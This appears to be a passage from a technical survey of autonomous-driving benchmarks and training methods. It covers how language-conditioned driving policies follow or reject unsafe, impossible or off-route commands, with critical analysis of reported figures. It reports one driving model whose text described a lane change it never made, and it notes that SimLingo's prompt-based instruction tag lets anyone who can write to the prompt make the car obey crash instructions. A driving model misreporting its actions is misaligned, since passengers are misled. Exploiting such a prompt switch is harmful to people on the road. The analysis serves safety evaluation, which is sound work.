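The infraction score, the penalty factor P in the Driving Score, can mislead in the opposite direction, because a car that stops early has fewer chances to commit the infractions that lower it. When BEVDriver received contradictory templates on the full routes, it completed 40.2% of the distance instead of 59.7%, and its infraction score rose from 0.820 to 0.897.

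A rough calculation shows how much of this rise the shorter distance can explain. If infractions happen at a constant rate per kilometre, the factor after 40.2% of the route would be

$$0.820^{\,40.2/59.7} \approx 0.875$$

That is about 70% of the improvement, with no change in how carefully the car drove. With paraphrases, the score rose to 0.957, and the same calculation accounts for less than a third of the rise. If the original scores came from another team's runs, a difference in set-up could explain some of the rest.

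For this reason, Hamid and colleagues recommend route completion as one of the main measures. Route completion reveals when a car has stopped making progress, but it also penalises a car that safely follows an off-route instruction. Collisions and traffic violations per kilometre would be a fairer measure of safety, as long as the experimenter also reports how far the car drove.

### Instructions that are unsafe when the car receives them

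LangAuto gives misleading instructions at random moments, when the road may be empty, whereas Xie and colleagues give theirs as a dangerous event begins. Their benchmark B2D-C, the closed-loop companion to NavSim-C, uses 150 Bench2Drive routes, five for each of 30 dangerous situations. For example, the car may be told to speed up to 15 m/s (34 mph) while a pedestrian is crossing. The instruction is its only navigation signal.

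In 15 of the 30 situations, the instructions are to turn or cross a junction without waiting. In nine, they are to stay in the lane despite a hazard in or beside it, such as a parked vehicle or an opening door. In the other six, they are to keep or raise the car's speed. None involves a turn where there is no road, so B2D-C tests unsafe instructions, not impossible ones. Many of the instructions would be harmless a few seconds later or on an empty street.

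Of the models that Xie and colleagues considered, only SimLingo and their own SafeDriveVLA accept free-form sentences. SimLingo's training included alternative instructions for the same scene, and users can add a tag to the prompt to prioritize either instructions or safety. SafeDriveVLA learned to predict, before planning a path, whether to follow, delay or override an instruction.

| Model | Driving Score | Success rate | Collisions | Traffic violations | Times off the route |
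|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, default | 72.8 | 36.7% | 66 | 60 | 18 |
| SimLingo, instruction tag | 56.3 | 12.7% | 166 | 57 | 32 |
| SimLingo, safety tag | 72.8 | 38.0% | 60 | 61 | 11 |
| SafeDriveVLA | 85.9 | 67.3% | 38 | 9 | 4 |

The clearest result is that SimLingo's collisions rose from 66 to 166 when a tag set it to give priority to instructions. The network's weights, the routes and the unsafe instructions were the same in both tests, so following instructions more closely caused most of the extra collisions. The 166 collisions happened on 150 routes, so some routes must have had more than one.

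The safety tag had much less effect. Collisions fell from 66 to 60, which is within the range of chance, and traffic violations rose from 60 to 61. Evidently, a safety tag doesn't enable the model to recognise which part of an instruction is dangerous. SimLingo's default behaviour may also have been about as cautious as its training allowed.

SafeDriveVLA succeeded on 101 of the 150 routes, compared with 57 for SimLingo with the safety tag. This difference is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. Xie and colleagues also trained a plain version of their model without the prediction step or the other component meant to detect conflicts. It had 46 collisions, compared with 60 for SimLingo, and 47 traffic violations. Adding the two components reduced collisions only slightly further, to 38, but cut traffic violations to 9. Most of the improvement in collisions over SimLingo therefore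 came from other differences between the models.

These counts don't show how many collisions the unsafe instructions caused, because Xie and colleagues don't report any runs of the 150 routes with harmless sentences. They compare SimLingo's 72.8 with its score of about 85 on ordinary Bench2Drive, but that benchmark has 220 routes and gives the model a command or a target point instead of a sentence. SimLingo may drive worse when given sentences, which would lower its score even on the same routes. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between SimLingo's tags.

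The wording may also make some dangers easier to recognise than they would be in a real car. Many of the instructions contain phrases such as "ignoring other factors" or "without stopping". A policy could learn to slow down whenever it receives these words, without checking for a pedestrian. Xie and colleagues say the danger depends on the scene, since the same sentence could be safe elsewhere. Giving the policy the same instructions on a clear road would show whether its response also depends on the scene.

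In one example of a rejected instruction, SafeDriveVLA was told to stay in its lane and hold 8 m/s with an obstacle ahead. It first drove at 10.7 m/s, then braked to 3.4 m/s, steered around the obstacle and sped up again to 8.9 m/s. Apart from the initial speed, this is close to what a careful driver would do.

In the other, the car was told to turn left at 8 m/s without stopping. When a white vehicle ahead made that dangerous, the car went straight on. It avoided a collision but also gave up the turn, which was still reasonable once the vehicle had gone. Xie and colleagues note that leaving the route lowers the car's score. Here the lower score is partly deserved, because the car rejected the whole instruction when it needed to reject only the speed and the order not to stop.

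### Instructions that are harmful in any situation

Xie and colleagues also built B2D-Adv, a test with instructions that would be harmful in any scene. It has only 15 routes, covering 13 types of dangerous situation. They drove each route with and without the harmful instruction, a comparison that B2D-C lacks.

| Model | Driving Score, ordinary | Driving Score, harmful instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
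| SimLingo | 95.7 | 76.0 | −19.7 |
| SafeDriveVLA | 94.7 | 83.9 | −10.8 |
| Plain version of SafeDriveVLA | 93.0 | 69.7 | −23.3 |

All three models drove these routes well under ordinary conditions, so poor basic driving can't explain the losses. SafeDriveVLA lost about half as many points as SimLingo. The plain version of SafeDriveVLA lost the most, which suggests that the added components helped more here than they did with collisions in B2D-C. If the ordinary runs used Bench2Drive's usual commands or target points, some of each model's loss could come from replacing those inputs with a sentence.

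A model can get a Driving Score of 76.0 despite hitting a vehicle on most of its routes. Under Bench2Drive's penalties, a car that hits one vehicle and still finishes the route scores 60. SimLingo would score 76.0 if it hit a vehicle on nine of the 15 routes and drove the other six perfectly. Six such collisions would give 84.0, almost exactly SafeDriveVLA's result, so the whole gap between the two models could come from three routes. Xie and colleagues report only the scores for this test, so the actual infractions may have been different.

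### Refusing a request and finding a safe alternative

A good response to a dangerous instruction avoids the dangerous action and finds a safe alternative. If a passenger asks the car to park in an occupied space, it should find somewhere else to stop without hitting the parked car. You et al. scored these two abilities separately in six closed-loop cases, which they added to Language2Drive's main test of paired instructions.

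In two of the six cases, the instruction is to park in an occupied bay. The other four instructions are to overtake unsafely, to follow another vehicle less than a second behind, to drive at 14 m/s or more despite the speed limit, and to cut in unsafely. You et al. decided in advance that the right response was a refusal in two cases, a safe fallback in two, and an alternative that keeps part of the request in the other two. They ran six systems on every case, for 36 trials in total.

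Only three trials met the full criteria, two by LMDrive and one by Qwen-Drive, and all three were refusals. None of the 24 trials that required a fallback or an alternative succeeded.

With no successes in 24 trials, these systems can't yet be relied on to find a safe alternative, but the result doesn't show that alternatives are harder for them than ordinary requests. On ordinary, feasible requests, the same six systems succeeded only about 5% of the time on average, and the best of them 12%. If safe alternatives were equally difficult, 24 trials would still produce no successes more than a quarter of the time.

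The systems carried out the prohibited action in only 3 of 36 trials but passed the safety check in 7, so in at least 26 trials the car neither did what the passenger asked nor drove safely. SimLingo never carried out the prohibited action or passed the safety check. LMDrive passed the check in five of its six cases, but only its two refusals counted as full successes.

The six cases include no harmless requests, such as parking in a free bay next to an occupied one, that closely resemble the dangerous ones, so a car that refuses everything could score as well on refusals as one that recognises the danger. The cases also don't test whether a car would explain a refusal, because the systems had no way to reply to the passenger.

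Some driving models generate text about what they are doing, but You and colleagues found that it doesn't always match the car's behaviour. In one of their ordinary tests, Alpamayo 1.5 was told to stay behind a slow truck and not overtake. It overtook the truck, but its text correctly described the pass, so a passenger reading it would at least have learned that the car had disobeyed. In another test, the model was told to keep its current lane and did so, but its text described a lane change, which would have misled a passenger.

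## Why ignoring commands is not the same as being safe

A car that ignored its passengers would do well on most tests of dangerous instructions. If someone told it to speed up while a pedestrian was crossing, it would brake as usual, because instructions would have no effect on how it drives. But nobody could direct such a car to a destination, and its good result would not show that it can recognise a dangerous instruction. A car that carried out every instruction, even one to drive into a wall, would still get full marks on a test made up of safe instructions.

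Xie and colleagues designed their tests around this problem, which they compare to the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in language models. Some simple algebra shows why one measurement is not enough. Let F be the share of safe commands that a policy follows, and R the share of unsafe commands that it rejects. Suppose the policy obeys each command with probability p, whatever the scene, and otherwise drives on as if it had received none. Leaving aside commands that match what it would have done anyway,

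$$F = p, \qquad R = 1 - p, \qquad F + R = 1$$

A developer can raise R by lowering p, but F then falls by the same amount. A policy with F = 0.3 and R = 0.7 looks fairly safe on wrong commands, yet it is no better than chance at telling correct commands from wrong ones. A policy with F = 0.8 and R = 0.7 must be using the scene. Both numbers have to come from the same network with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could get high values for both by measuring F with p close to 1 and R with p close to 0.

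### Every open road at the same junction

Hua and colleagues found that commands hardly affected the NAVSIM scores of TransFuser or their own model, which had a PDM score of 86.1 with commands and 85.9 with no navigation input. They also gave the released TransFuser network the command "unknown" at a roundabout and an open intersection, and it planned about as well as it did with the correct command.

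A planner can often infer the driver's route from the image, so Wu and colleagues gave planners several commands in the same scene. Their dataset NavControl, first published in December 2025, contains 14,918 junction scenes from NAVSIM. A program found these scenes by following the map forward from the car and listing the lanes leading out of each junction. It counted an exit as a left or right turn if its direction differed from the car's lane by more than 30 degrees. A scene qualified if at least two directions were open and the car could reach the junction within two seconds, which leaves time to start the turn within NAVSIM's four-second plan. The dataset has 34,268 pairs of scene and command, about 2.3 per scene. Its test set has 1,512 scenes and 3,531 pairs.

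Their first measure, NAVI, is 1 if the last point of the planned path lies on a lane of the commanded route, and 0 otherwise. The second, the Controllability Measure, multiplies NAVI by the PDM score and averages over all the commands that the scene allows:

$$\text{CM} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \text{NAVI}(T_c) \times \text{PDM}(T_c)$$

Here C is the set of feasible commands and T_c is the path that the planner outputs for command c. Take a junction with roads to the left, ahead and to the right, and a planner that always goes straight on with a PDM score of 0.92. Its path ends on the commanded route only when the command is "straight", so

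$$\text{CM} = \frac{0 + 0.92 + 0}{3} \approx 0.31$$

On NAVSIM itself, the same planner would score 0.92 if the human driver had gone straight. A planner that takes all three roads but clips the kerb on the right turn gets a CM of (0.92 + 0.92 + 0)/3, or 0.61.

Hydra-MDP, a planner that picks the best of several thousand candidate paths, had a PDM score of 91.4 on the NavControl test set but followed only 69.6% of the commands. Even that percentage overstates how well it follows commands, because they include the one the human driver carried out in each scene. A planner that ignored its commands and always did what the driver did would still follow 1,512 of the 3,531 (43%). Hydra-MDP followed about 2,458. If these included all 1,512 original commands, it followed only about 946 of the 2,019 alternatives (47%). TransFuser followed slightly fewer commands, 67.5%, but this is well above 43%,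 so it does respond to them, although its NAVSIM score suggests that they hardly matter.

Wu and colleagues also trained four planners on NavControl's additional commands. One is their own NaviHydra, which predicts whether each candidate path ends on the commanded route. Each cell gives the percentage before and after this training.

| Planner | Commands followed (NAVI) | PDM score | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
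| SSR | 62.8 → 70.2 | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 |
| TransFuser | 67.5 → 81.5 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 → 74.8 | 91.4 → 88.3 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9 → 87.6 | 91.4 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 77.5 |

After training, all four planners followed more commands but had lower PDM scores. TransFuser's subscore for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 96.7 to 88.8, although its CM rose. Wu and colleagues point out that turning is harder than driving straight on, with less room and more chances to hit something. If so, the planners' PDM scores were high before training partly because they skipped turns they had been told to make, which made them look safer.

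The TransFuser result also shows that a gain in following can hide a loss in safety, because the CM multiplies the two measures. Both need to be reported separately. A car that plans to stop before the junction would score as following every command under NAVI if the lanes there count as part of every route. A stopped car can have a PDM score of 0.58, so its CM would also be 0.58, about the same as TransFuser's before the extra training.

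The only wrong commands in NavControl are off-route ones, which a policy should obey, so a planner that obeyed every command could get a perfect score.

### Two opposite requests in the same scene

Language2Drive (You et al., October 2026) applied the same idea to spoken-style requests in closed-loop tests. Its 128 CARLA requests form 64 pairs. The two runs in each pair start with the same map, other vehicles, sensor history and random seed, and differ only in the request. One run might ask the car to turn left and the other to go straight on, or one to pass a slow truck and the other to stay behind it. Both requests are feasible, but no single drive can satisfy both. To succeed, the car has to complete the request in time without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light.

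Let s₀ and s₁ be 1 if the car succeeds on the first and second request, and 0 if it fails. Single success S is the average of (s₀ + s₁)/2 over all pairs, and paired success P is the average of s₀s₁. For any one pair,

$$\frac{s_0 + s_1}{2} - s_0 s_1 = \frac{|s_0 - s_1|}{2}$$

The right-hand side is one half if exactly one request succeeds, and zero if both succeed or both fail. Averaging over the pairs gives

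$$S - P = \frac{q}{2}$$

where q is the share of pairs with exactly one success. A car that always turns left, tested on left-or-straight pairs, has S = 50%, P = 0 and q = 100%.

A policy that ignores the request can score above zero on P only if it behaves differently in the two runs by chance. Suppose it turns left with probability r and goes straight on otherwise. It completes the pair if it turns left in the first run and goes straight on in the second, which has probability r(1 − r), or at most 25%. You et al. warn that giving both runs the same seed does not fully prevent such chance differences, because separate processes may still draw different random numbers.

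None of the six main systems came close to a 25% paired success rate. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo had the highest rate, 1.04%, each succeeding in two of 192 paired attempts (64 pairs in three wordings). Across the six systems, 93.2% of successful drives belonged to pairs in which the other drive failed. LMDrive had the highest success rate on single drives, 12.24%, but completed no pair.

The 93.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The six systems succeeded on only 118 of 2,304 drives, about 5%, and a system that fails nearly every drive will rarely succeed on both requests in a pair. If each system kept its own success rate but its results on the two requests were independent, about 91% of successes would still lack a counterpart. The figure therefore mainly shows that the systems rarely completed the tasks. Many tasks, such as parking in a named bay or visiting two bays in a given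 order, were also much harder than following a turn command. Only seven of the 64 pairs are simple choices at a junction.

An open-loop version of the test distinguishes more clearly between a model that cannot carry out a request and one that ignores it. It uses 241 pairs of opposing requests, set at 126 moments in Waymo's recorded dataset WOD-E2E. Each pair contains either requests to stop and to go, or requests to drive slowly and at normal speed. The model DriveMA-2B succeeded on 38.4% of single requests, so it could often plan the right behaviour. If its successes were independent, it would have succeeded on both requests in about 35 pairs. It did so in three, which is close to the result expected from a model that does the same thing whatever the request.

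The four models tested also planned similar paths for the two requests in each pair. In a larger set of 441 pairs from the same dataset, the two reference paths were 3.96 metres apart on average, but each model's two planned paths were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart on average.

You et al. also ran 30 pairs of closed-loop drives in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Alpamayo 1.5 completed all 60 drives without a collision or leaving the road, and it scored 97.17 out of 100 for progress along the intended path. However, it fulfilled only seven of the 60 requests, and never both in a pair. The drives had deadlines of 7 to 13.8 seconds, so the 100% safety result covers about ten minutes of driving at most.

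Failing a pair is also easy in these scenes. Most of the requests are about speed, and in one pair the requested speed is 19.25–20.75 km/h in one run and 21.25–22.75 km/h in the other. A careful human driver could miss such a narrow band, but one who was trying to comply would at least change speed. Alpamayo's speed typically differed by 0.21 km/h between the two runs of a speed pair, and over all pairs its two paths were typically 0.15 metres apart. By comparison, two cars whose speeds differ by 2 km/h would be almost 3 metres apart after five seconds.

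SimLingo responded more to commands, with paths typically 2.61 metres apart, and completed one pair, the only pair that any of the eight systems completed. It also hit something or left the road in about a third of its drives. SimLingo was trained on simulated images, so the unfamiliar scenes may explain many of these failures, and unstable driving could account for some of the distance between its paths. Even so, someone choosing between the two systems by safety score would pick the other system, whose driving the passenger could hardly influence.

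### Following instructions on empty roads

A car that fails to change lanes in traffic may be ignoring the instruction or waiting for a gap. CARLA-F, which Xie and colleagues published in October 2026, removes the need to wait. It has no other vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists, and every traffic light is green, so the car should carry out each instruction at once. Each of the 210 routes gives a speed to reach, then one or more manoeuvres that the road allows. Routes can share a starting point and then diverge, which penalises a policy that chooses its manoeuvres from the view alone.

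The car passes a turn if it ends up within 15 metres of the correct end point, and a lane change if it spends most of the last fifth of the distance in the correct lane. Once it fails a manoeuvre, all later ones on that route also count as failures.

SimLingo followed 52.4% of the manoeuvre instructions given as sentences. It completed 84% of left turns and 80% of right turns, but no lane changes. Setting its tag to prioritise instructions didn't help. With ordinary commands instead of sentences, it completed 15% of lane changes to the left and 7% to the right. The published percentages fit a total of 62 lane changes, 33 to the left and 29 to the right.

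Lane changes are probably the best measure of instruction following in this test. A car approaching a junction has to take some path, so a policy that ignores the instruction will sometimes match it by chance. On an empty road with two lanes, nothing in the image calls for a lane change, so the car changes lanes only if the instruction affects its path.

Xie and colleagues contrast the zero with an 83% success rate for lane changes in SimLingo's own open-loop test. *SimLingo* (2025), which introduced the model, explains that a program takes a recorded moment, computes an alternative path into another lane, and pairs it with an instruction. The model then plans one path from that moment. According to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses the same test, a lane change succeeds if the planned path ends closer to the end of the alternative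 path than to that of the original.

This rule is lenient. If the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, a path that ends just over 1.75 metres to the side counts as a success, although the car would be straddling the lane marking. In closed loop, the car also has to complete the lane change, replanning many times from positions further and further across. *SimLingo*'s alternative lane-change examples excluded moments when the car was already changing lanes, so none of them showed the model how to finish a lane change that an instruction had started. The model may therefore have steered back to the middle of its lane, but nobody has tested this explanation.

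### Following plotted against safety

Xie and colleagues plotted how well each model follows instructions on CARLA-F against its Driving Score on B2D-C, their benchmark of unsafe instructions. The best models are in the upper right corner. A model is on the frontier if no other model does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. In the table, which gives the main points, the plain version is SafeDriveVLA without its two added components, and the version without a world model lacks the network that predicts what would happen if the car obeyed.

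| Model | Instructions followed, CARLA-F | Driving Score, B2D-C |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, default | 52.4% | 72.8 |
| SimLingo, instruction tag | 55.6% | 56.3 |
| SimLingo, safety tag | 55.6% | 72.8 |
| Plain version, one fifth of the data | 65.3% | 70.6 |
| Plain version, all the data | 55.1% | 79.2 |
| SafeDriveVLA without world model | 59.8% | 87.3 |
| SafeDriveVLA | 83.0% | 85.9 |

SimLingo's instruction tag did more harm than good. With it, the model completed about ten more instructions out of 311 on empty roads, but scored 16.5 points lower when the instructions were unsafe. The safety tag produced the same gain without the loss, so the tags did not simply trade caution for obedience.

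More surprisingly, with five times as much training data, the plain version's score on unsafe instructions rose from 70.6 to 79.2, while its rate of following instructions on empty roads fell from 65.3% to 55.1%. The same happened to the other two versions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though Xie and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

The fall in following suggests that more data may have made the model less responsive to instructions of every kind, rather than better at recognising dangerous ones. The B2D-C scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, since either change would raise them. Better general driving would also raise them, and the two measurements can't show how much each change contributed. The model may have become less responsive because, in most recordings, the view alone predicts what the expert driver does. More recordings would then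 strengthen the link between view and action more than the link between instruction and action.

The version without a world model has the highest safety score but follows only 59.8% of instructions. SafeDriveVLA follows 83.0% and scores 1.4 points lower on safety. At full data, these are the only two models on the frontier between safety and instruction-following, and most users would choose SafeDriveVLA. But these percentages leave out speed instructions, and SafeDriveVLA missed the requested speed by 4.28 m/s on average, compared with 1.44 m/s for SimLingo.

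The plot is also limited because the two benchmarks differ in more than the safety of their instructions. CARLA-F has no traffic, while B2D-C has traffic and a dangerous event on every route. A policy could do well on both by obeying instructions when the road is empty and ignoring them when anyone is near. It would then ignore even a safe instruction to turn left on a busy street. To rule this out, a test also needs safe instructions in traffic.

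### Requirements for a test of command rejection

A sound test therefore has to give both safe and wrong commands to the same policy in the same scenes, with traffic, so that the policy can't tell from the scene alone which kind it has received. The test also has to run in closed loop, because a car that starts a wrong turn may recover or end up in more danger. The table shows how well existing tests meet these requirements. "In total" means that following safe commands affects the overall score but isn't scored separately.

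| Test | Scores following of safe commands | Wrong commands | Same scene with different commands | Closed loop | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues' benchmark | No | Impossible, missing | Partly | Yes | No |
| LangAuto | In total | Impossible | No | Yes | Yes |
| NavControl | Yes | Off-route only | Yes | No | Recorded |
| NavSim-C | No | Impossible, unsafe | No | No | Recorded |
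| CARLA-F | Yes | None | Partly | Yes | No |
| B2D-C | No | Unsafe | No | Yes | Yes |
| B2D-Adv | In total | Unsafe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language2Drive, main pairs | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | In some scenes |

B2D-Adv comes closest, because it runs each route with and without a harmful instruction. But it has only 15 routes, and its Driving Score combines obedience and safety in one number. None of the tests deliberately includes mistimed commands.

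Tests should report collisions and traffic violations separately from the road the car took, as TransFuser's CM illustrates. They should also repeat each drive several times, whereas You and colleagues used a single seed for each system.

Existing datasets could supply much of what is missing. NAVSIM has three commands, so NavControl's 1,512 test scenes allow 4,536 combinations of scene and command, of which Wu and colleagues use the 3,531 that are valid according to the map. The other 1,005 are commands to take a road that doesn't exist or that the car can't legally enter. A researcher could run the same planners on these commands and measure F and R at the same junctions. This test would still be open-loop, but a closed-loop version could add a third request to each junction pair in Language2Drive, to turn where there is no road.

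## Training a policy to reject bad commands

Recordings of good driving contain no impossible commands, so training a policy to reject them requires examples in which the command and the right action differ, and a rule for deciding the right action. Researchers have made such examples by relabelling recordings, simulating new drives, and marking when an expert driver held back. After training, the policy must still follow safe commands.

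### Relabelling recorded frames

An early method is CANDID, which Wang and colleagues built in 2019 from the CARLA recordings of Codevilla and colleagues. It separates the issued command, which the planner sends, from the executed command, which the car carries out. In the recordings the two are always the same. The team copied recorded frames and changed the issued command but kept the image, the speed, the driver's action and the executed command.

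| Recorded frame | Issued command | Executed command |
|---|---|---|
| Between junctions | Stay in lane (original) | Stay in lane |
| Between junctions | Straight on | Stay in lane |
| Between junctions | Turn right | Stay in lane |
| Between junctions | Turn left | Stay in lane |
| Left turn at a junction | Turn left (original) | Turn left |
| Left turn at a junction | Stay in lane | Turn left |

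"Stay in lane" is the default command, which other CARLA studies call "follow lane". In these recordings it occurs only away from junctions, so a program can safely label any turn command away from a junction as wrong. When the program changes the command at a junction to "stay in lane", the example represents a missing command, and the recorded driver's choice is a safe response. This relabelling requires no new driving or human labels.

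The network then learns the distribution

$$p(a, c_{exe} \mid c_{iss}, x) = \int p(a \mid c_{exe}, z, x)\; p(c_{exe} \mid c_{iss}, z, x)\; p(z \mid x)\; dz$$

Here x is the camera image and speed, a is the action, and z is a list of 64 numbers for variation in the driving that x does not determine. The policy rejects bad commands in the middle factor. If x shows a straight road and the issued command is "turn left", this factor should give most of the probability to the executed command "stay in lane". The network computes the steering only after this step.

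Choosing a category before a steering angle should help when a command is missing, because the network has to choose one road. A network that maps images directly to steering can average left and right at a T-junction and drive into the barrier. In the team's demonstration, CANDID turned right smoothly at a T-junction when it received only "stay in lane".

For the main test, the team changed 10% of the simulator's commands at random. CANDID reached its destination on 83% of trips in the training town and 65% in a new one. The earlier model that did best in the training town, a branched network with some hand-written corrections, succeeded on 19% of trips there and 10% in the new town. The team's own model without the second command variable succeeded on 88% of trips with correct commands and 18% with the altered ones. This drop is about what we would expect if a trip involved 15 commands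 and any wrong one made it fail (0.88 × 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.18).

Wang and colleagues don't report how CANDID drives when every command is correct, so we don't know how much its training weakens its response to correct commands. The effect can't have been large on these routes, because a car that skipped many turns would not have reached 83% of its destinations. It could be larger on other data. Suppose 80% of the recorded frames lie between junctions and the rest divide equally among the three junction commands. After relabelling, about 7 frames pair "turn left" with turning left for every 80 that pair it with staying in the lane. If the network can't detect the junction in the image, it will probably miss the turn.

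The relabelling also leaves a large gap, because it adds no examples of commands to take a turn that a junction lacks. At a junction that offers only straight on and right, the recordings contain those two commands and the program adds copies with "stay in lane", but it never adds a copy with "turn left". It can't do so automatically, because a recording of a right turn doesn't show whether the driver could have turned left. If the left turn was open, the new label would teach the car to disobey a good command. In the training examples, "turn left" always means turning left at junctions and staying in the lane elsewhere, so the network has to guess what to do at a junction with no left turn.

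Carton and colleagues later tested this kind of impossible command at 30 junctions, but they did not test CANDID. CANDID's own test, which changed commands at random, included some wrong turn commands at junctions, but the results combine these with turn commands on straight roads, which training had covered.

CANDID does cover some mistimed commands, though not by design. When a "turn right" command arrives too early or just after the turn, the car is on a stretch of road where the relabelled frames teach it to stay in its lane. If an early command is still active at the junction, the car can carry it out there. CANDID covers no unsafe commands, because the town had no traffic and the drivers ignored the traffic lights.

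### Simulating what the car could have done

*SimLingo* creates its examples by changing the drive as well as the instruction, a method called Action Dreaming. It starts from a recorded moment in CARLA, including the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. These vehicles repeat their recorded movements for ten steps, or 2.5 seconds, while a simple motion model computes where the car would have gone under different steering and speed. A program then checks the new path for collisions. There are several kinds of alternative:

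- The car speeds up, brakes, or aims for a random speed between 0 and 35 m/s (78 mph).
- It moves into another lane, which can be an oncoming lane, a parking lane or the pavement.
- It drives towards an object such as a traffic cone or another vehicle, at a speed that gets it there in time to hit it.
- It crosses a stop line or passes a stop sign.

Each alternative comes with an instruction, a safety label and, if it is unsafe, a sentence explaining why. Because one image now has several right answers, the network can't determine the correct one from the image alone.

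The instruction tag trains the network to follow even unsafe instructions, so the correct response to "drive into the cone" is a path into the cone. With the safety tag, the network is trained to determine whether an instruction is safe and reject it if it isn't. Half of the training samples are ordinary expert driving, and about a quarter carry each tag. Many of the instructions with the safety tag are safe, and the network should follow them.

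In open-loop tests, the average success rate rose from 28.22% for a model trained only on CARLA's standard commands to 72.96%. (The first model's five category scores in the paper's table average 24.52%, so the gain may be slightly larger.) However, these tests use the instruction tag and measure whether the model follows instructions, including ones that a car on the road should reject, so a planned path into a cone counts as a success. *SimLingo* gives no success rate for rejecting unsafe instructions with the safety tag.

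The best evidence on rejection comes from B2D-C, where the safety tag hardly reduced SimLingo's collisions. There are two possible reasons, though neither has been tested. First, half of the situations in B2D-C involve turning or crossing a junction without waiting, and Action Dreaming has no category for turns at junctions. Second, the collision check covers only 2.5 seconds. At 8 m/s a car travels 20 metres in that time, so the check would pass an instruction that leads to a crash 30 metres away.

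The network can sometimes reject commands that Action Dreaming doesn't cover. In one closed-loop drive, it received the command "turn right" at an intersection with no road to the right. Its planned path wavered, but the car went straight and stayed on the road. This is a single example that the developers chose to show.

Action Dreaming did not make ordinary driving worse. SimLingo's Driving Score on Bench2Drive was 84.41 without the extra data and 85.07 with it, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

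The method's main drawback is that it trains a car to crash when instructed to. The instruction tag is text in the prompt, so anyone who can write to the prompt can switch this behaviour on. CANDID has a similar weakness, since setting the executed command directly can still force the car onto the pavement, but that variable is inside the network, where a passenger can't reach it.

### Marking when the expert held back

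Even when a command is correct, an expert driver often has to wait before carrying it out. Xie and colleagues used these moments to train SafeDriveVLA. A program labeled each frame with one of three modes, based on what the expert did in the next 2.5 seconds. "Strict" means the expert carried out the command at once, "cautious" means partly or slowly, and "fallback" means not at all.

| Command | Strict | Cautious | Fallback |
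|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the road, go straight | Drives faster than 6 m/s with little braking or sideways movement | Anything else | Stays stopped, or brakes hard without moving sideways |
| Turn left or right | Covers at least 70% of the distance possible in the time | Covers 10–70% | Covers less than 10% |
| Change lane | Starts to move across in the first 30% of the distance driven | Starts later | Never moves across, or only in the last 10% |

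Of 3,225 sampled training frames, 24% were labeled strict, 32% cautious and 44% fallback. These labels take almost no effort to produce and don't require any dangerous driving, but they only describe how the car moved and don't explain why it moved that way.

The fallback label therefore covers both delaying a turn and giving it up. In one published example, the network predicts fallback at a red light, where the turn is only delayed. In the B2D-C example with the white vehicle, the car gave up the turn.

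Lane changes pose a further problem because the command starts well before the car changes lanes. As a result, 71% of the sampled frames with a command to change left and 78% of those with a command to change right count as fallback. The rule doesn't check whether the next lane was occupied, so the network may have learned to delay lane changes even on an empty road.

The expert's commands also came from the correct route. The modes cover commands that are unsafe at that moment, but not a "turn left" where there is no road to the left.

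SafeDriveVLA predicts the mode before it plans the path:

$$p(m, y_{1:10} \mid o, c, w) = p(m \mid o, c, w)\ \prod_{t=1}^{10} p(y_t \mid m, y_{<t}, o, c, w)$$

Here o is the camera image, c is the navigation signal, and w is a preview of the scene. The network first chooses the mode m, then ten small movements y that together cover 2.5 seconds. Every movement depends on m, so the mode affects the driving rather than only describing it. Xie and colleagues checked this by forcing each mode in turn. When a vehicle blocked the road ahead, the car planned to stay almost still in fallback mode but still planned to move forward in strict and cautious modes. A wrong mode could therefore cause a dangerous plan even if the rest of the network works normally.

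The predicted mode matched the program's label on 90.2% of 600 frames that the network had not trained on. If the frames had the same mix of modes as the training sample, always guessing the most common mode for each command would match about 56%. Accuracy was lowest for left turns, at 77%, where the correct mode often depends on small differences in the oncoming traffic. All 600 frames came with the expert's commands, so this accuracy doesn't measure how often the network recognises a wrong command.

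### Previewing what would happen if the car obeyed

The preview w comes from a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the car makes certain movements. SafeDriveVLA uses it to preview strict obedience:

1. A program identifies the command. If the signal is a sentence, it looks for phrases such as "turn left".
2. It selects a fixed series of movements for that command, which is an average of 20,000 recorded paths.
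3. The world model predicts the scene at half-second intervals over the next 2.5 seconds, as if the car made those movements.
4. The driving network receives a compressed version of these predictions along with the image and the command, and then predicts the mode.

A separate network compresses the camera images into lists of numbers, and the world model predicts these lists rather than pictures. The world model takes two consecutive images for each scene because a single image doesn't show how fast other vehicles are moving.

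Xie and colleagues measured how much each part contributed by adding the parts one at a time. The first three columns of numbers come from CARLA-F, the test on empty roads.

| Version | Lane changes followed, left and right | All manoeuvres followed | Speed error | B2D-C Driving Score | B2D-C success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12.1%, 20.7% | 55.1% | 2.62 m/s | 79.2 | 45.3% |
| With modes | 15.2%, 24.1% | 59.8% | 4.05 m/s | 87.3 | 70.5% |
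| With modes and world model | 63.6%, 72.4% | 83.0% | 4.28 m/s | 85.9 | 67.3% |

The modes mainly improved safety. On their own, they cut traffic violations from 47 to 10 but collisions only from 46 to 40. The larger drop in violations fits the labels, since an expert waiting at a red light is one of the clearest cases of fallback.

The world model mainly improved command following. Turns changed little because the car already made most of them. The gains came from lane changes and from going straight on at junctions, which rose from 52.0% to 84.7%. Xie and colleagues think the version with modes alone was too cautious because it couldn't predict the results of obeying, and that adding the preview let the system identify when obeying was safe.

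A simpler explanation for at least part of this gain is that the preview depends on which command the program identified, so it gives the driving network a second copy of the command in a form that is hard to overlook. Lane changes are especially hard to overlook. The recorded paths for these commands hardly moved sideways, so the team replaced them with a shift of 3.5 metres in the first half-second. This sideways speed of 7 m/s is far beyond what a car can do in ordinary driving, and should make lane-change previews easy to distinguish from the others. CARLA-F also has no traffic, so its previews contain few dangers for the network to rule out.

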